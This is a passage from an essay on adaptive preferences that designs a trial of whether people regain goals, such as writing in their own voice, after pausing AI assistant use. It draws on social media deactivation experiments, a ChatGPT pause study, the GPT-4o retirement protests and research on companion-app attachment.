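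People may not fit these predictions neatly, because the group with several styles may also learn something new. If Ana's tutor helps her write a personal report and her colleagues love it, she has a good reason to care about her voice again, even if she also had good reasons to drop it in March. A large rise in the weight she gives to her voice is therefore evidence of adaptation only if she has learned nothing new about what a voice is good for. A weight that stays low does not prove learning, because some adaptations may last after their cause has gone.

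### A worked example

Suppose the average weight on "own voice" falls from 0.6 in January to 0.2 in July. After three months it is 0.5 in the group with wider options and 0.25 in the group that continued. Recovery is the share of the lost weight that comes back:

recovery = (weight after the three months − weight in July) / (weight in January − weight in July)

- Wider options: (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 75%
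- Continued as before: (0.25 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 12.5%
- Difference: 62.5 percentage points

The small rise in the group that continued is expected, because the researchers selected people whose weight had fallen, and some of them will have answered in an unusually low month. Subtracting that group's rise corrects for this and for anything else that would have happened anyway. Because the researchers assigned the wider options at random, the remaining 62.5 points are probably an effect of those options and the help that came with them. Much of the fall therefore depended on circumstances that the trial could change, as we would expect if many of these people had adapted.

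The group that paused helps to show which circumstances mattered. If its weight rose only to 0.3, a recovery of 25%, time away from the assistant explains little, and most of the effect came from the tutor or the new styles. If it rose to 0.45, a recovery of 62.5%, most of the effect came from stopping alone, and habit or a raised standard becomes a more likely explanation.

An average of 0.5 can also hide large differences between people. Everyone may have recovered somewhat, or three-quarters of the group may have returned to 0.6 while the rest stayed at 0.2. In the second case, the trial may have included both people who had given up and people who had changed their minds. Calculating recovery for each person is risky, though, when the original loss was small. Someone who goes from 0.25 to 0.2 and then to 0.3 has a recovery of 200%, which may be just noise. The researchers should publish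 the weights as well as the percentages.

These results don't establish whether 0.2 or 0.5 is the better weight for anyone to have. Calling the change a "recovery" assumes that January was the healthy state. Someone who trusted July's goals could describe the same figures as a tutor moving people 0.3 away from what they had come to want. Ana's January ideal came from one teacher, and the trial may have revived it by giving her another. Even if her July weight rested on a false belief that she could not write, correcting that belief shows only that she had a bad reason for the weight, and she might have a good reason as well.

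The researchers also chose which options to add. If they had given participants free evenings instead of a tutor, the weight on "own voice" might have stayed at 0.2, and some of them might have found they would rather see their friends.

### Whether old options changed places

The trial can also check for the reversals in ranking that Elster thought no change in the feasible set could justify. In January, participants rank ways of preparing a report, such as writing alone, asking a colleague to read a draft, and filling in the office template. All of these stay available throughout the trial. Participants rank them again at each later stage, imagining they have no assistant that day.

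Suppose Ana preferred asking a colleague to using the template in January, but in July she preferred the template. The assistant's arrival did not make her colleague's comments worse. If she goes back to her old ranking when she has more options, and reverses it again when the familiar assistant returns, her options are probably shaping her ranking. If she keeps the new ranking at every stage, she may have learned something, for instance that this colleague never reads past the first page.

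Participants should be able to mark two options as equal, since Elster allowed that a preference could fade into indifference. The researchers also have to allow for careless answers. If 30% of the people given wider options return to their old ranking, and 10% of those who continued as before also do, only the 20-point difference is evidence that the options mattered.

### Experiments that took something away

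Nobody seems to have run a trial like this, but researchers have paid people to give up social media. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They offered some of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. People who left Facebook for six weeks reported slightly better moods, by 0.06 standard deviations. The improvement for Instagram was 0.04 standard deviations, but was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the many outcomes they tested.

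Their comparison group also stopped briefly, so that everyone felt part of the same kind of study and nobody had a special reason to drop out or guess what the researchers hoped to find. In Ana's trial, the group that continues could also pause for a day.

The experiment also shows that taking away an app can change little if people replace it with others. People spent most of the time they saved from Facebook, and all of the time they saved from Instagram, on other smartphone apps. Likewise, if Ana's employer blocks her assistant and she switches to a rival that writes in the same smooth style, she hasn't really taken a break from that style.

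An earlier Facebook experiment, by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, comes closer to measuring what people want. After a period without Facebook, people used it much less and put a lower value on it. This could be because their habit had weakened or because they had learned that life without Facebook is pleasant.

Zhao and colleagues did something similar with chatbots in mid-2026. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of common assistants, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Most participants, like Ana, used ChatGPT mainly for productivity.

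Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. The time they spent working did not measurably change. When the researchers asked how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to other people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI. Those friends and colleagues had presumably been available before, so a pause may remind people of options they had stopped considering.

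Two weeks after people could use AI again, the difference in loneliness remained, at 0.16 standard deviations. The longer pause had also left people feeling more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 standard deviations each. Neither of these two differences had been significant when the pause ended, so a researcher who stopped measuring then would have missed them. "Autonomous" here refers to a score on a questionnaire about psychological needs, not to having wants of one's own in Elster's sense.

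The effect on loneliness was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts, but did not depend on how much time they spent using ChatGPT each day. If the same is true of goals, a trial that covers only a few weeks of use may find little change to reverse.

After the longer pause, participants also reported using AI less than the comparison group did, but among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ reliably. A trial of Ana's goals should therefore record what people do as well as what they report. Zhao and colleagues did not ask about goals, so we cannot tell whether anyone regained an ambition.

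### The removal of GPT-4o

OpenAI carried out a much larger withdrawal, though it didn't intend it as an experiment. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. Many users protested, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, it explained that some paying users had said they needed more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. By then, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day.

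The announcement set off more protests, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributed partly to the newer model's colder personality. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported that supporters were still asking OpenAI in October 2026 to release GPT-4o so that they could keep it.

A campaign this long shows that some people were attached to GPT-4o, but the attachment could be of several kinds. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 13% described depending on the model for work, 27% described a personal bond with it, and 6% described both. One user had built a creative business around GPT-4o, while others mourned it as a friend.

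Some people were also angry that OpenAI had taken the choice away. Users' rights came up in 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing a choice, against 14.9% of other posts, but friendship and grief were not reliably more common. People can resent losing an option they hardly used. Wu, who collected 61,846 posts over eight months, likewise found that people defended GPT-4o partly for what they had gained from long use, and partly because they thought the replacement was inadequate or the decision unreasonable.

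People in almost any row of the prediction table could protest. A person who has learned which style suits her work will object to losing it, and so will someone who is merely used to it or feels unable to cope without it. Protest is least typical of adaptation, because someone who readily fits her wants to what is available would soon settle for GPT-5, as the fox settles for having no grapes. People who still want GPT-4o eight months later have evidently not adapted to losing it. The users who adapted are more likely to be among those who posted nothing.

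More specific questions can distinguish some kinds of attachment. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a study that asked users of the companion app Replika how they would feel about losing their companion, a pet, or other things they liked, such as an app or car. Users did not expect to be much more disappointed by losing the companion than by losing other technology, but they expected to mourn it more than anything except a pet. The same researchers compared Reddit posts and found stronger signs of loss when Replika removed its erotic roleplay than when OpenAI replaced its model. A trial could ask Ana separately whether she would be disappointed, inconvenienced or bereaved.

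The removal has other weaknesses as a test of adaptation. Nobody had recorded these users' goals beforehand, and OpenAI did not choose at random who would lose the model. Users lost a familiar style but kept an assistant that would write for them, so those who had stopped writing alone had no new reason to start again. The model's return was also a flawed test because, as Wu notes, from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had selected. After February 2026, GPT-4o was still available to developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

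The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and people write such posts for an audience, so they are a poor guide to what other users prefer. The 0.1% of users who still chose GPT-4o are no better a guide, because the rest may have found the newer models better or may have accepted the default without thinking about it.

### Dropout, length and harm

People who leave a trial can distort its result. Suppose a fifth of the group with wider options drops out because they find practising miserable, and their weight on "own voice" stays at 0.2. If the others average 0.5, the average for the whole group is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44. Recovery is then 60%, but counting only the people who stayed would put it at 75%.

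In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people with the easier task were more likely to drop out. Of those who stopped using the assistant for one day, 74% completed the survey at the end of the two weeks, compared with 86% of those who stopped for the full two weeks. The bonuses may explain this, because the longer pause earned $80 and the shorter one $5.71. Researchers could pay everyone the same amount for completing the final survey, including people who had gone back to the assistant early. Kirk and colleagues kept 91% of participants in their four-week trial, with no difference between groups, by paying an hourly wage and bonuses for completed weeks.

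Money also limits how long a trial can last. At the $40 a week that Zhao and colleagues offered, a three-month pause would cost $520 a person, or $104,000 for a group of 200. A two-week pause would cost less, but it gives people little time to regain a skill that faded over six months. If the weight on "own voice" had not moved by then, the researchers could not tell whether people had changed their minds or just needed more practice.

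Payment also affects who takes part. Someone who would not give up her assistant for $40 a week may depend on it, or may earn more than that by using it. Either way, the results would not apply to her.

Some people should not pause their use of an assistant even if they are willing. A man with dyslexia who relies on one at work could lose his job, and someone who uses one for comfort during a crisis could be in danger. Researchers should exclude them, although the trial would then provide little evidence about the people most likely to be dependent. Others could reduce their use gradually and leave the trial at any time. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm and end the session, weekly debriefings and, at the end, advice on relationships with AI. Their results suggest that researchers should handle the ending carefully even when the model has been cold. Among participants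 who said goodbye to the most distant version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for the other versions.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) observes that companies change AI companions without their users' consent. Researchers running a trial can ask for consent, but Ana's is complicated because her goals change between January and July. She could agree in January to a possible pause and be asked again in July, when she should be free to refuse even if she agreed earlier. People who have given up may refuse more often because they no longer see anything to regain.

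The researchers can wait until the trial is over to say which result they expect, but they must tell Ana beforehand that it could leave her wanting something she had been content without. If the tutor leaves in October and her deadlines are still as tight, she may have her old ambition back but no time to pursue it. Researchers who try to revive such a wish should be prepared to keep helping people who want to act on it.
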